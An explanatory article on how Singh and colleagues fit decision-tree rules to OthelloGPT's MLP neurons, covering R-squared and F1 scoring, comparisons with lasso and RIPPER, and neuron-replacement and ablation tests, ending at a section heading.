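Some rules can be shortened. If a path contains the answers "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty", only one state is left, so Singh and colleagues replace the pair with "E2 is mine". The shorter rule means the same thing and is easier to read, but the tree has still used two of its four questions to establish one fact.

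The rule can be simplified further when a regression tree's last split separates strong responses from weaker ones, say an average of 2.2 from one of 1.6, and both leaves count as on. The neuron is then on either way, so the split can be dropped from the rule.

The rule for the second neuron includes the condition "D1 is not theirs", but the neuron responds to the row pattern whatever is on D1. The condition appears only because the tree split the positions by D1 before it tested the row. A "not" in one of these rules may therefore result from the order of the tree's splits, rather than show that a disc on that square inhibits the neuron.

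The rule also misses 15 of the 135 active positions, all of them in the mixed leaf. It never predicts "on" wrongly, so its F1 score is 0.94. A depth-4 tree therefore cannot always express even two short patterns exactly.

The rule contains less information than the tree because it keeps the conditions but drops the average activation of each leaf. R-squared measures how well those averages predict the neuron's activation, so it applies to the tree. The OR-of-ANDs rule read from that tree may describe the neuron better or worse than the R-squared value indicates.

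### Other ways to find the relevant facts

Singh and colleagues also used RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns ANDs directly. It finds a rule that picks out many "on" positions, sets aside the positions that rule covers, and looks for another rule among the rest. Because each rule is built from scratch, it has less need for conditions like "D1 is not theirs", which a tree's rules inherit from earlier splits.

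They turned RIPPER's ordered list of rules into a score for each fact f:

w(f) = sum over the rules r that contain f of F1 × (1 / length of r) × (1 / rank of r)^0.7

F1 measures how well the rules predict when the neuron is "on", the length is the number of facts in the rule, and the rank is the rule's place in the list. A fact scores highly if it appears in short rules near the top of the list for a neuron that the rules predict well. Suppose the second made-up neuron has an F1 score of 0.9, with the diagonal pattern as its first rule and the row pattern as its second. The facts about D1 and E2 score 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 each. The facts about C1 and C2 score 0.18 each because their rule comes second. "C0 is empty" is in both rules, so it scores 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48. Singh and colleagues kept the facts whose scores were at least two standard deviations above the mean.

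The neuron's weights are a different kind of evidence, which requires no games. If its input weights point along the linear probe's direction for "D1 is theirs", that fact raises the neuron's weighted sum, and if they point the opposite way, the fact lowers it. Singh and colleagues measured this alignment using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They compared the weights with five kinds of probe direction (mine, theirs, empty, flipped and just played), which match the kinds of fact available to the trees. They again picked out values more than two standard deviations from the mean.

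A tree or RIPPER may select a fact only because it tends to accompany the real cause in random games. Reading facts from the neuron's weights avoids this problem, but the weights show only how each fact raises or lowers the weighted sum, not which combinations of facts are enough to switch the neuron on. Because the two methods can go wrong in different ways, a fact that both select is more likely to be one the neuron depends on.

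### Looking up neurons by pattern

Once every neuron has a rule, a researcher can use a Python tool from Singh and colleagues to find the neurons whose rules a given board pattern satisfies. A query for "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine" would return the second made-up neuron, because these three facts make the first of the two ANDs in its rule true, and the OR joining them needs only one true part.

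Conditions left over from the tree's layout can cause a search to miss a neuron. This neuron responds every time to the row pattern "C0 is empty, C1 is theirs, C2 is mine", but the second AND also requires that D1 is not "theirs". A strict search for the row pattern would miss the neuron unless the query included the D1 condition. Failing to find a neuron is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't respond to a pattern than finding it is evidence that it does.

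An experimenter can use the lookup to choose which neurons to ablate for a given pattern. Singh and colleagues also intend it as a benchmark for other interpretability methods, since researchers can check whether a new method finds the same neurons in OthelloGPT for the same behaviour.

A rule that describes when a neuron fires doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the model. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each one's tree matched "the latest move flipped G2", and compared the output weights of the top four with the probe directions. Two of the neurons write "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, as expected after a flip. The other two have different functions related to G2. All four fire under nearly the same condition, so someone looking for the neurons that update G2 would need to inspect the output weights as well as the rules.

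### Checks on the amount of data and the choice of inputs

To test whether 6,000 games are enough, Singh and colleagues fitted binary trees to 60, 600, 6,000, 12,000 and 30,000 games and counted the neurons whose trees had an F1 score above 0.7 on 500 other games. The count almost stopped rising at about 6,000 games. They used 6,000 games for the regression trees to save computing time.

The trees in this test had a depth of 8, so they could have up to 256 leaves, compared with 16 for a depth-4 tree. According to scikit-learn, the number of samples needed to fill a tree doubles with each level, so a depth-8 tree needs about 16 times as much data as a depth-4 tree. If 6,000 games are enough for the larger trees, they should be more than enough for the smaller ones. The test does not directly cover regression trees, which have the harder task of predicting how active a neuron is. Still, a shortage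 of games is an unlikely reason for a depth-4 tree to fit badly.

The other check tested whether the choice of inputs affected the fit. The trees receive the true state of the board, but a neuron's input comes from the model's internal vector, which may represent the board incorrectly. If the model wrongly represents D1 as "mine", a neuron that detects an opposing disc there will stay off, and a tree that uses the true board can't predict this failure. Singh and colleagues therefore fitted other trees that used the outputs of linear probes as inputs, since these show the board as the model represents it. These trees did about as well as those that used the true board.

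This is expected in the later layers, because linear probes read the board almost perfectly after layer 5, so the two sets of inputs are nearly identical there. The result makes it unlikely that errors in the model's own board explain why trees fit so many layer-5 neurons poorly. It also means that researchers can use the true board, which is easier to obtain and doesn't depend on how well a probe is trained.

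## Measuring the fit with R-squared

The fitting procedure returns a tree for every neuron, even those barely related to any of the 320 facts, so each tree needs a score for how well it fits. Singh and colleagues used R-squared for trees that predict a neuron's activation and the F1 score for trees that predict only whether the neuron is on or off.

### From remaining variance to R-squared

R-squared compares the tree's errors with the errors of a much cruder guess, the neuron's average activation:

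R² = 1 − Σ(a − p)² / Σ(a − m)²

Here a is the neuron's activation in one position, p is the tree's prediction for that position, and m is the average activation. Both sums run over all the test positions. Dividing each sum by the number of positions turns the fraction into remaining variance over total variance, so R-squared is the share of the variance that the tree accounts for.

The first made-up neuron of the previous section outputs 2 in 100 of 1,000 positions and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.36. Its tree improves with each question:

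| Questions | Variance left | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| D1, E2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| D1, E2, C0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best possible score is 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. The score can also be negative, because a model can do worse than the average (scikit-learn documentation for *r2_score*). A tree's score can't be negative on the positions used to fit it, because each leaf predicts the average of its own positions, but it can be negative on new games if the tree has fitted chance patterns in the old ones.

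The score should therefore come from held-out games. Holding out single positions would not be enough, because successive positions in a game differ by only one new disc and a few flips. If a tree were fitted to moves 30 and 32 of a game and tested on move 31, the test position would be nearly the same as the ones used for fitting. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also recommend testing an explanation on data that were not used to produce it.

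Singh and colleagues describe a separate test set of 500 games for their binary trees, but do not say which games they used to compute the R-squared values. The choice probably makes little difference to the values, because such shallow trees have little room to overfit.

### What F1 measures

Now suppose that only 50 of the neuron's 100 firings come from the diagonal pattern. The other 50 come from a second pattern that the tree misses, and they fall evenly across its other leaves. The total variance is still 0.36. The tree correctly predicts 2 for the 50 positions with the diagonal pattern. For each of the remaining 950 it predicts their average, 100/950 or about 0.105, which leads to two kinds of error:

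- In the 50 missed firings, the squared errors add up to 50 × (2 − 0.105)² = 179.5.
- In the 900 positions where the neuron is off, they add up to 900 × 0.105² = 10.0.

The total is 189.5, or 0.189 per position, so R-squared is 1 − 0.189/0.36 = 0.47.

The F1 score treats the same tree as a classifier. Precision is the share of the positions predicted "on" in which the neuron really is on, here 50 out of 50, or 1. Recall is the share of the neuron's "on" positions that the tree finds, here 50 out of 100, or 0.5. F1 is their harmonic mean:

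F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A rule that predicted "on" in every position would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

R-squared and F1 punish different failures. R-squared depends on how far off each prediction is, and squaring makes large errors count most. F1 counts only whether the neuron is on the predicted side of the threshold. Two more made-up neurons, again with 1,000 positions each, show how far the scores can diverge:

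| What the tree gets wrong | R-squared | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| It misses 50 of 100 equally strong firings | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| It finds all 100 firings but predicts 2 for each, when half are 0.5 and half are 3.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| It finds 100 firings of strength 3 but misses 100 of strength 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

In the last case, the missed firings count as "on" because 0.35 is more than 10% of the maximum. They barely affect R-squared because an error of about 0.3 is small compared with the neuron's main response. Whether the tree describes this neuron well depends on whether the weak firings have much effect on the rest of the model, which neither score measures.

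Simpler scores can be badly misleading. In the missed-pattern example, the tree is right about on and off in 950 of the 1,000 positions, an accuracy of 95%, and a rule that never predicted "on" would still reach 90%. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring an explanation on neurons and similar units from vision and language models. They took labels that marked where a unit's concept was present and either removed half of them at random or added as many again at random. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of units for which it did:

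| Score | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Removing half the labels corresponds to the missed-pattern example, where precision stays at 1 however many firings the tree overlooks.

Oikarinen and colleagues did not test R-squared, but it is closely related to correlation. When each leaf predicts the average of its own positions, R-squared equals the square of the correlation between predictions and activations. On new games, R-squared is stricter than correlation because it also penalizes predictions that are all too high or all too low.

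In a second test, on units whose function was already known, they measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and F1 0.81. They suggest that reducing activations to on and off discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron. This is a reason to trust R-squared more than F1 where the two disagree, unless the question is only when a neuron fires.

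### What a cut-off of 0.7 means

Singh and colleagues treat a neuron as rule-based when its tree scores above 0.7. For R-squared, this means the tree leaves less than 30% of the variance unexplained. The typical error is larger than that figure suggests because variance is in squared units. It can be up to about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) times the neuron's standard deviation. The example neuron's activation is always either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a tree at the threshold would have a typical error of about 0.33.

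They apply the same cut-offs to F1, but the same number sets a different standard on each scale. Take the neuron with 100 equal firings in 1,000 positions, and a tree that never predicts "on" wrongly. It can miss this many firings and still pass:

| Cut-off | By R-squared | By F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 |

For this neuron, an R-squared of 0.8 is about as demanding as an F1 of 0.9. The number of neurons whose R-squared is above 0.7 can't be compared with the number whose F1 is above 0.7.

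The 0.7 threshold is a convention with no theoretical basis, and a neuron at 0.69 behaves much like one at 0.71. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to the same text in separately trained copies of a model. They used a cutoff of 0.5 on their own scale and conceded that there was "no principled threshold". Other research on Othello uses different cutoffs. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis on a transformer trained on 6×6 Othello, fits trees to learned features and reports how many exceed an F1 of 0.99. Lin's group used both 0.99 and 0.9 for their pattern neurons.

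Singh and colleagues also count the neurons that pass at 0.8 and 0.9. The size of the drop at a stricter cut-off indicates how many neurons had passed narrowly. Using several cut-offs also helps show whether a comparison between layers or fitting methods depends on the cut-off, since one might have more passing neurons than another at 0.7 but fewer at 0.9.

### What a high score leaves open

A tree can score well using the wrong fact. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 exactly when fact A holds, in 100 of 1,000 positions. Fact B holds in 95 of those positions and in 5 others. A tree that splits only on B has an R-squared of 0.89, although the neuron doesn't respond to B. If A were among the 320 facts, the fitting procedure would choose it, because splitting on A leaves no variance unexplained. If A is missing from the list, as the move number is, the tree has to use B instead and may still pass the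 cut-off easily.

The same problem arises whenever researchers study a simpler stand-in for part of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it the proxy fidelity problem: two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal algorithms, so matching outputs do not identify the mechanism. A tree that matches a neuron's activations has matched its outputs. The neuron computes those outputs by passing a weighted sum of its inputs through GELU, not by applying a series of tests as the tree does.

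R-squared also depends on which games are used to score the tree. In the missed-pattern example, half the firings came from each pattern and the score was 0.47. In other games, the neuron might again fire in 100 of 1,000 positions, but with 90 of the firings coming from the second pattern. R-squared would then drop to 0.07, although the neuron and the tree are the same. If the second pattern is rare in random games, the tree scores well on them but fails in positions where that pattern is common.

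Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found failures of this kind in small transformers trained to match brackets. They replaced the vectors used to compute one head's attention weights with versions reduced to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements like those in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

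Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. When the head was forced to attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original's performance. These experiments simplified attention rather than MLP neurons, so they show that such gaps can occur but don't measure how large they are for trees. The trees for OthelloGPT come from random games, and one way to look for a gap would be to test them on championship games, in which players choose their moves deliberately.

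Like F1, R-squared does not measure whether the neuron affects the model's predictions. A neuron with output weights of zero could have an R-squared of 1 and no effect on any move. R-squared also does not depend on the scale of the activations, so a neuron whose activation ranges from 0 to 0.01 can score as high as one whose activation ranges from 0 to 2.

### Are trees better than simpler methods?

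An R-squared of 0.7 would be less impressive if a plain weighted sum of the same facts did equally well. Singh and colleagues compared the regression trees with lasso regression, which predicts the activation as

p = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₂₀x₃₂₀

Each x is 1 if a fact holds and 0 otherwise. Lasso chooses the constant b and the weights w that minimize the average squared error plus a penalty, λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₂₀|). Every non-zero weight adds to the penalty, so lasso sets the weight of an unhelpful fact to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer facts in the sum. The largest remaining weights indicate which facts matter most for the neuron.

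A weighted sum cannot express "all of these at once". Suppose a neuron outputs 2 when three independent facts all hold, each of which is true half the time, and 0 otherwise. The best weighted sum, before any penalty, predicts:

| Facts that hold | Neuron's activation | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.5 |
| one | 0 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 0.5 |
| three | 2 | 1 |

Its R-squared is 0.43, and the penalty can only lower its R-squared on the positions used to fit it. A tree with three questions has an R-squared of 1.

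Lasso would fit some neurons better than a tree. If a neuron's activation rises by the same amount for each of eight independent, equally common facts that is true, a weighted sum reproduces it exactly. A depth-4 tree can test only four of the facts on any path, so its R-squared is 0.5. The better method therefore depends on whether a neuron responds to particular combinations of facts or to how many of them are true.

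In OthelloGPT, the trees consistently had higher R-squared values than lasso. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons have sharp boundaries that a small set of ANDs describes well. However, GELU may create much of that sharpness. Before GELU, the response of the hypothetical C6 neuron in the first section is an exact weighted sum of facts, which lasso could recover. GELU then flattens the lower values. Lasso would be a stronger baseline if it were fitted to the sum before GELU, with GELU then applied to its predictions, but Singh and colleagues report only lasso fits to the activation itself.

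The binary trees were compared with RIPPER (Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction), the algorithm that learns one AND at a time. To make a rule, RIPPER adds conditions until the rule covers few "off" positions, then prunes conditions that do not help on held-out data. The trees had higher F1 scores than RIPPER, which used the same facts and the same definition of "on".

RIPPER's lower scores are more surprising than the result for lasso because RIPPER, like a decision tree, can express an OR of ANDs. The difference must therefore come from how RIPPER searches for rules and when it stops. The comparison shows that trees fit these neurons better than RIPPER does, but not that the neurons resemble trees.

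### Checking the facts against the weights

All of these scores measure how well a method predicts activations. Singh and colleagues also tested whether each method picks out the facts that the neuron's own weights favour. As before, the measure of alignment between a neuron's input weights w and the probe direction d for a fact is

cosine similarity = (w · d) / (|w| |d|)

where w · d is the sum of the products of matching entries and |w| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors.

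With five kinds of direction for each of 64 squares, a neuron has up to 320 such values. The facts whose values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean form its reference set, F_probe. Singh and colleagues compared this with F_method, the top-ranked facts chosen by the tree, lasso or RIPPER, in two ways:

- Containment = |F_method ∩ F_probe| / |F_probe|
- Jaccard index = |F_method ∩ F_probe| / |F_method ∪ F_probe|

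Here ∩ means the facts in both sets, ∪ means the facts in at least one, and bars around a set mean the number of facts in it. Suppose a neuron's weights align with "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine", and oppose "D1 is mine" and "E2 is theirs". The reference set then has five facts. If a tree uses the first three and "F3 is theirs", the two sets share three facts and contain six in total. Containment is 3/5 = 0.6, and the Jaccard index is 3/6 = 0.5.

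Singh and colleagues describe containment in words as the fraction of the method's facts that are in the reference set, which would be 3/4 here. Their formula instead gives the fraction of the reference set that the method finds. By the formula, a method could reach a containment of 1 by selecting all 320 facts. Its Jaccard index would be lower, because every unneeded fact enlarges the union.

The example also shows why a correct tree may score well below 1. A square can be in only one of its three states, so "D1 is theirs" implies that D1 is not "mine". The tree needs only one of these facts, while the weights may single out both.

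Trees did best on both measures. The reference set is an estimate, though Singh and colleagues treat it as ground truth, citing earlier research and their own finding that the model has no second linear copy of the board. The estimate depends on trained probes and on a cut-off at two standard deviations, which is as much a convention as 0.7. If a neuron's 320 values followed a normal distribution and the cut-off used their own mean and standard deviation, about 15 would pass even if the neuron were unrelated to the board.

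The check also depends partly on the games. The neuron's weights are the same whichever games a researcher samples, but the probe directions, like the trees, are learned from random games. If two squares usually change owner together in those games, the probe for one may partly detect the other, and a tree may confuse the same two squares. Agreement between the tree and the weights would then be weaker evidence about either square than it seems.

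The comparison between methods is more reliable than any single score because all three methods are scored against the same reference set. If anything, that set should favour lasso, since both describe a neuron by giving each fact a separate weight, but the trees still matched the set better than lasso did.

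## How much of a layer the trees capture

Of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, 913 (44.6%) have a depth-4 tree with an R-squared above 0.7. Singh and colleagues show the counts for the other layers, and for cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9, in a chart without exact numbers. Layers 5 and 6 are the most rule-like.

They attribute this to the model's two stages. Layers 5 and 6 identify legal moves, and because legality is an OR of ANDs, a neuron that helps with this is likely to have a short rule. Neurons in earlier layers work with a partly computed board state and information that attention has gathered from earlier moves.

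The explanation is plausible, but the choice of facts also favours layers 5 and 6. The 320 facts describe the finished board and the latest move. If a neuron in layer 1 responded only to the move played three turns ago, a single question would describe it, but the fact needed for that question is not among the 320. In the 6×6 Othello model that Zhang studied, where the trees could also use several previous moves, the share of sparse features with a near-perfect tree fell with depth, from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. Those trees described learned features rather than neurons, so the two trends are not directly comparable.

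### Why 44.6% is not a share of the layer's work

Neurons differ greatly in how much they contribute. Lin and colleagues' few hundred pattern neurons, for example, covered most of the board patterns. The count therefore does not show that rules explain 44.6% of what layer 5 does.

To go from neurons to the layer, start with what the MLP block adds to the residual stream:

y = c + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈w₂₀₄₈

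Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢ is its output vector of 512 numbers, and c is a constant vector. Replacing every activation with its tree's prediction pᵢ gives an approximate output ŷ. R-squared for the whole output then has the same form as for one neuron, with squared distances between vectors in place of squared differences between numbers:

R²(layer) = 1 − Σ|y − ŷ|² / Σ|y − ȳ|²

The sums run over the test positions, and ȳ is the block's average output.

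Take a made-up block with two neurons, A and B. Their activations are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Their output vectors are at right angles, but B's is three times as long. Length counts squared, so B contributes nine times as much variance to the output:

| | A | B | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of the tree | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Length of the output vector | 1 | 3 | |
| Variance contributed to the output | 1 | 9 | 10 |
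| Variance the tree leaves unexplained | 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Half the neurons pass the 0.7 cut-off, and the average R-squared is 0.55. The block's R-squared is 1 − 7.3/10 = 0.27. If A had the long output vector instead, the count and the average would stay the same, but the block's R-squared would be 0.83.

If the output vectors are at right angles, the block's R-squared is a weighted average of the neurons' R-squared values, where each neuron's weight is the variance of its activation times the squared length of its output vector. The count of 913 gives no information about these weights, and it doesn't determine even the plain average. For layer 5, that average would be 0.31 if every passing neuron were barely above 0.7 and the rest were at 0, but 0.83 if the passing neurons were all at 1 and the rest were just short of 0.7.

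The variance of an activation depends on how often the neuron fires as well as how strongly. The made-up neuron from earlier, which outputs 2 in 100 of 1,000 positions, has a variance of 0.36. If it fired in only 10 positions, the variance would be about 0.04. A neuron for a rare board pattern therefore has little effect on the layer's R-squared, even if the model cannot find the legal move without it when the pattern occurs.

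Pruning experiments show that a count of features can be a poor measure of how much of a layer's function they account for. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) replaced each MLP block in the 6×6 model with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using sparse features, and removed the least active features until accuracy began to fall. In layer 1, 205 of the 820 features that ever fired were enough to keep legal-move accuracy at 99.5%, compared with 99.62% for the original model. Since three quarters of the features could be removed, a count that includes them is a poor guide to how the layer does its job. In the last layer, 800 features were enough, and only two of those had a tree with an F1 above 0.99.

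### Overlapping output vectors

In a real layer, the output vectors of the 2,048 neurons cannot all be at right angles to each other, because a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 such directions. When output vectors are not at right angles, the trees' errors can cancel or reinforce each other.

Suppose two neurons have the same output vector. Each activation is the sum of a part that its tree predicts, with variance 0.8, and an uncorrelated part that the tree misses, with variance 0.2. Both trees have an R-squared of 0.8. Call the predictable part s and the missed part r, and ignore constants:

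| Activations | What the pair adds together | R-squared for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| s + r and s − r | 2s | 1 |
| s + r and −s + r | 2r | 0 |

In the second row, both neurons follow their rules well, but the rule-following parts cancel, so the layer's output is entirely what the trees missed. It is unknown whether this happens much in OthelloGPT. Lin and colleagues got the impression from individual cases that the model's heuristics often cancel one another out, so it is worth checking.

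The layer's R-squared also treats every direction of the output as equally important, though later parts of the model may ignore some of them. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes a way to weigh a neuron by its effect on one particular neuron in a later layer. Leaving aside the rescaling of the residual stream, neuron i adds aᵢ(wᵢ · u) to that later neuron's weighted sum, where u is the list of the later neuron's input weights. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so the variance of the contribution is

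Var(aᵢ) × (wᵢ · u)²

Most such dot products were close to zero, so a neuron can have a long output vector and still affect only a few later neurons. In the two-neuron block, the trees predict the signal a later neuron receives with an R-squared of 0.9 if its input weights point along A's output vector, but only 0.2 if they point along B's. How much of the layer the trees capture therefore depends on which later computation one considers, and the natural choice is the one that produces the model's predicted moves.

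### Replacing neurons with their trees

Singh and colleagues tested the trees against those predictions. While the model ran, they replaced the activation of each neuron above the cut-off with the value its tree predicted. All other neurons kept their real activations. They did this in the first N layers, for increasing N, and separately in the last N. They left out layer 7, whose pattern neurons mostly suppress moves.

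Working from both ends is useful because an error's effect depends on which layer it occurs in. Later layers may correct an error in layer 1, as they correct the misfires of L1N421, but they may also build on it. An error in layer 6 passes through only one more layer.

They measured the damage in two ways. Accuracy records whether the model still picks out legal moves. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the full list of probabilities before and after the replacement:

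KL = Σ P(move) × ln(P(move) / Q(move))

The KL divergence compares P, the original model's probability for each move, with Q, the altered model's, and is 0 only if the two agree on every move. Suppose a position has four legal moves. The original model gives each of them 25%, and the altered model gives them 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Accuracy is unchanged because the four legal moves still rank above all the others, but the KL divergence is 0.05 nats.

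When Singh and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, accuracy stayed high and KL divergence stayed low. As a control, they set the same neurons' activations to zero or fixed them at their averages. Both controls sharply reduced performance, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

The control is essential because OthelloGPT can lose a great deal and still choose legal moves. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar changed the input to the last MLP block so that it contained only the vector from after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's attention. Anything that layers 1 to 6 had written could reach the block only through that attention step. Over 1,024 games, the share of illegal top moves rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. An F1 score for the full set of legal moves fell more, from 0.993 to 0.961. Singh and colleagues' finding that accuracy survived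 the replacement could therefore have meant only that the neurons were dispensable, but the damage from removing them rules that out.

### Reading the comparison

Some of the trees' advantage over the two controls is built in. A neuron's mean squared error under each treatment follows from its average activation m, its variance v and its tree's R-squared. The right-hand column uses the same made-up neuron, firing in 100 of 1,000 positions (m = 0.2, v = 0.36):

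| New activation | Mean squared error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | v + m² | 0.40 |
| The average | v | 0.36 |
| The tree's prediction, with R-squared at the cut-off | 0.3v | 0.11 |

Any tree that passes the cut-off brings the error below 30% of what fixing the neuron at its average would cause. It would therefore be surprising if the trees damaged the model more than that would. The cut-off doesn't guarantee that the remaining error is harmless, since it might fall in directions that strongly affect the final map's output, or add up across hundreds of neurons. The low KL divergence is evidence against both possibilities, so it is more informative than the gap between the trees and the controls.

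The trees have another advantage over fixing neurons at their averages when the replacement covers several layers. The main trees use the true board, which comes from a program that plays out the game. Replacing neurons in layers 0 to 4 may damage the model's representation of the board, but the trees in layers 5 and 6 still receive the correct board and can write correct information back into the residual stream. Neurons fixed at their averages can't do this. Trees that use probe readings from the altered model would lose this advantage, because the damage would affect their inputs too.

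The damage may be concentrated in layers 5 and 6 because these layers have the most neurons above the cut-off, so the controls disable more neurons there. Removing equal numbers of neurons from each layer would show whether a rule-based neuron in layer 5 matters more than one in layer 2.

### The neurons below the cut-off

The experiment left the neurons that failed the cut-off unchanged. In layer 5, these 1,135 neurons, over half the layer, still contributed fully to the output. The result is good evidence that the passing trees are accurate enough for the model's task, but it cannot show that rules account for the layer, because the altered layer still contains all the activity that the rules fail to describe.

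Layer 5 can be altered in several ways, depending on what happens to each group:

| The 913 passing neurons | The other 1,135 | What the result would measure |
|---|---|---|
| trees | real activations | whether the passing trees are accurate enough |
| averages | real activations | how much the model needs the passing neurons |
| real activations | averages | how much the model needs the other neurons |
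| trees | averages | whether the passing trees suffice by themselves |
| trees | trees | whether depth-4 trees account for the layer |

Singh and colleagues' replacement and its control correspond to the first two rows. The last row is the test of the whole layer. Its result would be easiest to read against a run with all 2,048 neurons fixed at their averages:

share recovered = 1 − KL(all trees) / KL(all averages)

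A value of 1 means that the trees reproduce the layer's effect on the predictions, and 0 means that they do no better than constants. For example, if replacing every neuron in the layer with a constant raised the KL divergence to 0.5 nats, and replacing them all with trees raised it to only 0.1, the trees would recover 80% of the effect. The measure is similar to R-squared for the layer's output, but it weights each neuron by its effect on the predicted moves.

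The test in the fourth row, which keeps the rules and discards everything else, is harsher, and its result may depend heavily on what replaces the discarded parts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares three common replacements for a component's output: zero, its average, and its value on another input. When the researchers removed the components that a prediction needed, the three choices gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When they kept only those components and replaced the rest, 33% of predictions were preserved with zeros and 3% with outputs from other inputs. The same set of rules could therefore look partly sufficient or nearly useless, depending on the replacement. Maar's failed test of flipping rules in OthelloGPT was also a keep-only test, with all other neurons set to their averages, which may partly explain why it found so little.

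In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried something close to the last row on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They replaced one MLP block with a transcoder of 32,768 sparse features. One language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, and another used the explanation to predict how active the feature would be in a given text. When they fed all these predictions back into Pythia, it predicted the next word about as poorly as it did with the block's output set to zero, and comparably to a version of Pythia that had seen only 10–15% of its training data.

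The main cause was false positives. Only 32 features should be active at a time, so even a predictor that correctly classified 99% of the inactive features would turn on about 320 of them. The real predictors correctly classified roughly 80%. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, which removed many false positives but also turned off features that should have been active.

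The trees for OthelloGPT are less exposed to this failure. They predict the neurons directly, without a transcoder, and each leaf predicts an average of real activations, so a tree with no useful splits gives roughly the neuron's average instead of a false alarm. Replacing all of layer 5 might well work better than it did in Pythia.

Paulo and Belrose also tried different ways of choosing which features to replace when replacing only some of them. Replacing the best-explained features first did less damage than replacing features at random, which did more damage than zeroing the block. A cut-off of 0.7 likewise selects the best-fitting trees, so the small loss from replacing the 913 neurons cannot be extrapolated to the other 1,135.

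## Testing whether neurons do what their rules say

A neuron whose rule is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" may not help the model find the move to C0. Its activation could correlate with that board pattern, and so fit the rule well, even if later layers don't use it and the model relies on other neurons to find the move.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL fit their descriptions and whether the model uses those neurons. They chose descriptions written by GPT-4 that scored in the top 0.6%. As predictions of when the neurons fire, these had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. To test whether the model used the neurons, they wrote prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another input, and checked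 whether the answer changed to match that input. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the output.

Ablation is a simpler intervention. If ablating the neuron for C0 lowers the probability of that move, the neuron contributed to it.

A drop in performance is hard to interpret without a control, because removing parts of a network may do general damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed most important for a task. With one selection method, accuracy on that task fell only 0.7 percentage points further than when they zeroed the parts chosen for other tasks. Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

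### One pattern as target, another as control

Singh and colleagues tested the rules on each of the 60 playable squares:

1. They chose two three-square board patterns that make the square legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control.
2. They used their lookup tool to find the neurons whose rules the target pattern satisfies.
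3. From 500 test games, they collected positions that contain the target but not the control, and positions that contain the control but not the target.
4. They set the neurons from step 2 to zero in both groups of positions and measured how far the square's probability fell.

For C0, the target might be the diagonal through D1 and E2, and the control might be the row through C1 and C2. If the rules are right, C0 should lose much more probability in positions with the diagonal than in positions with the row. The neurons and the square are the same in both groups of positions, so general damage should affect both groups.

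Patterns near the centre of the board may occur at different stages of the game from patterns near the edge. Singh and colleagues therefore matched the two patterns for distance from the four central squares, counted in steps along rows and columns. The match cannot be exact everywhere. For example, from the corner A0, the diagonal pattern ends on C2, two steps from the nearest central square, while the row pattern ends on A2, four steps away. With random assignment, such differences should favour the target about as often as the control.

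Even if every rule is correct, the probability can change in the control positions. A neuron with the rule "diagonal pattern OR row pattern" matches the target, so the lookup returns it, but it also helps predict the move in the control positions. The control therefore measures both general damage and the effect of such shared neurons.

### How large the effect is

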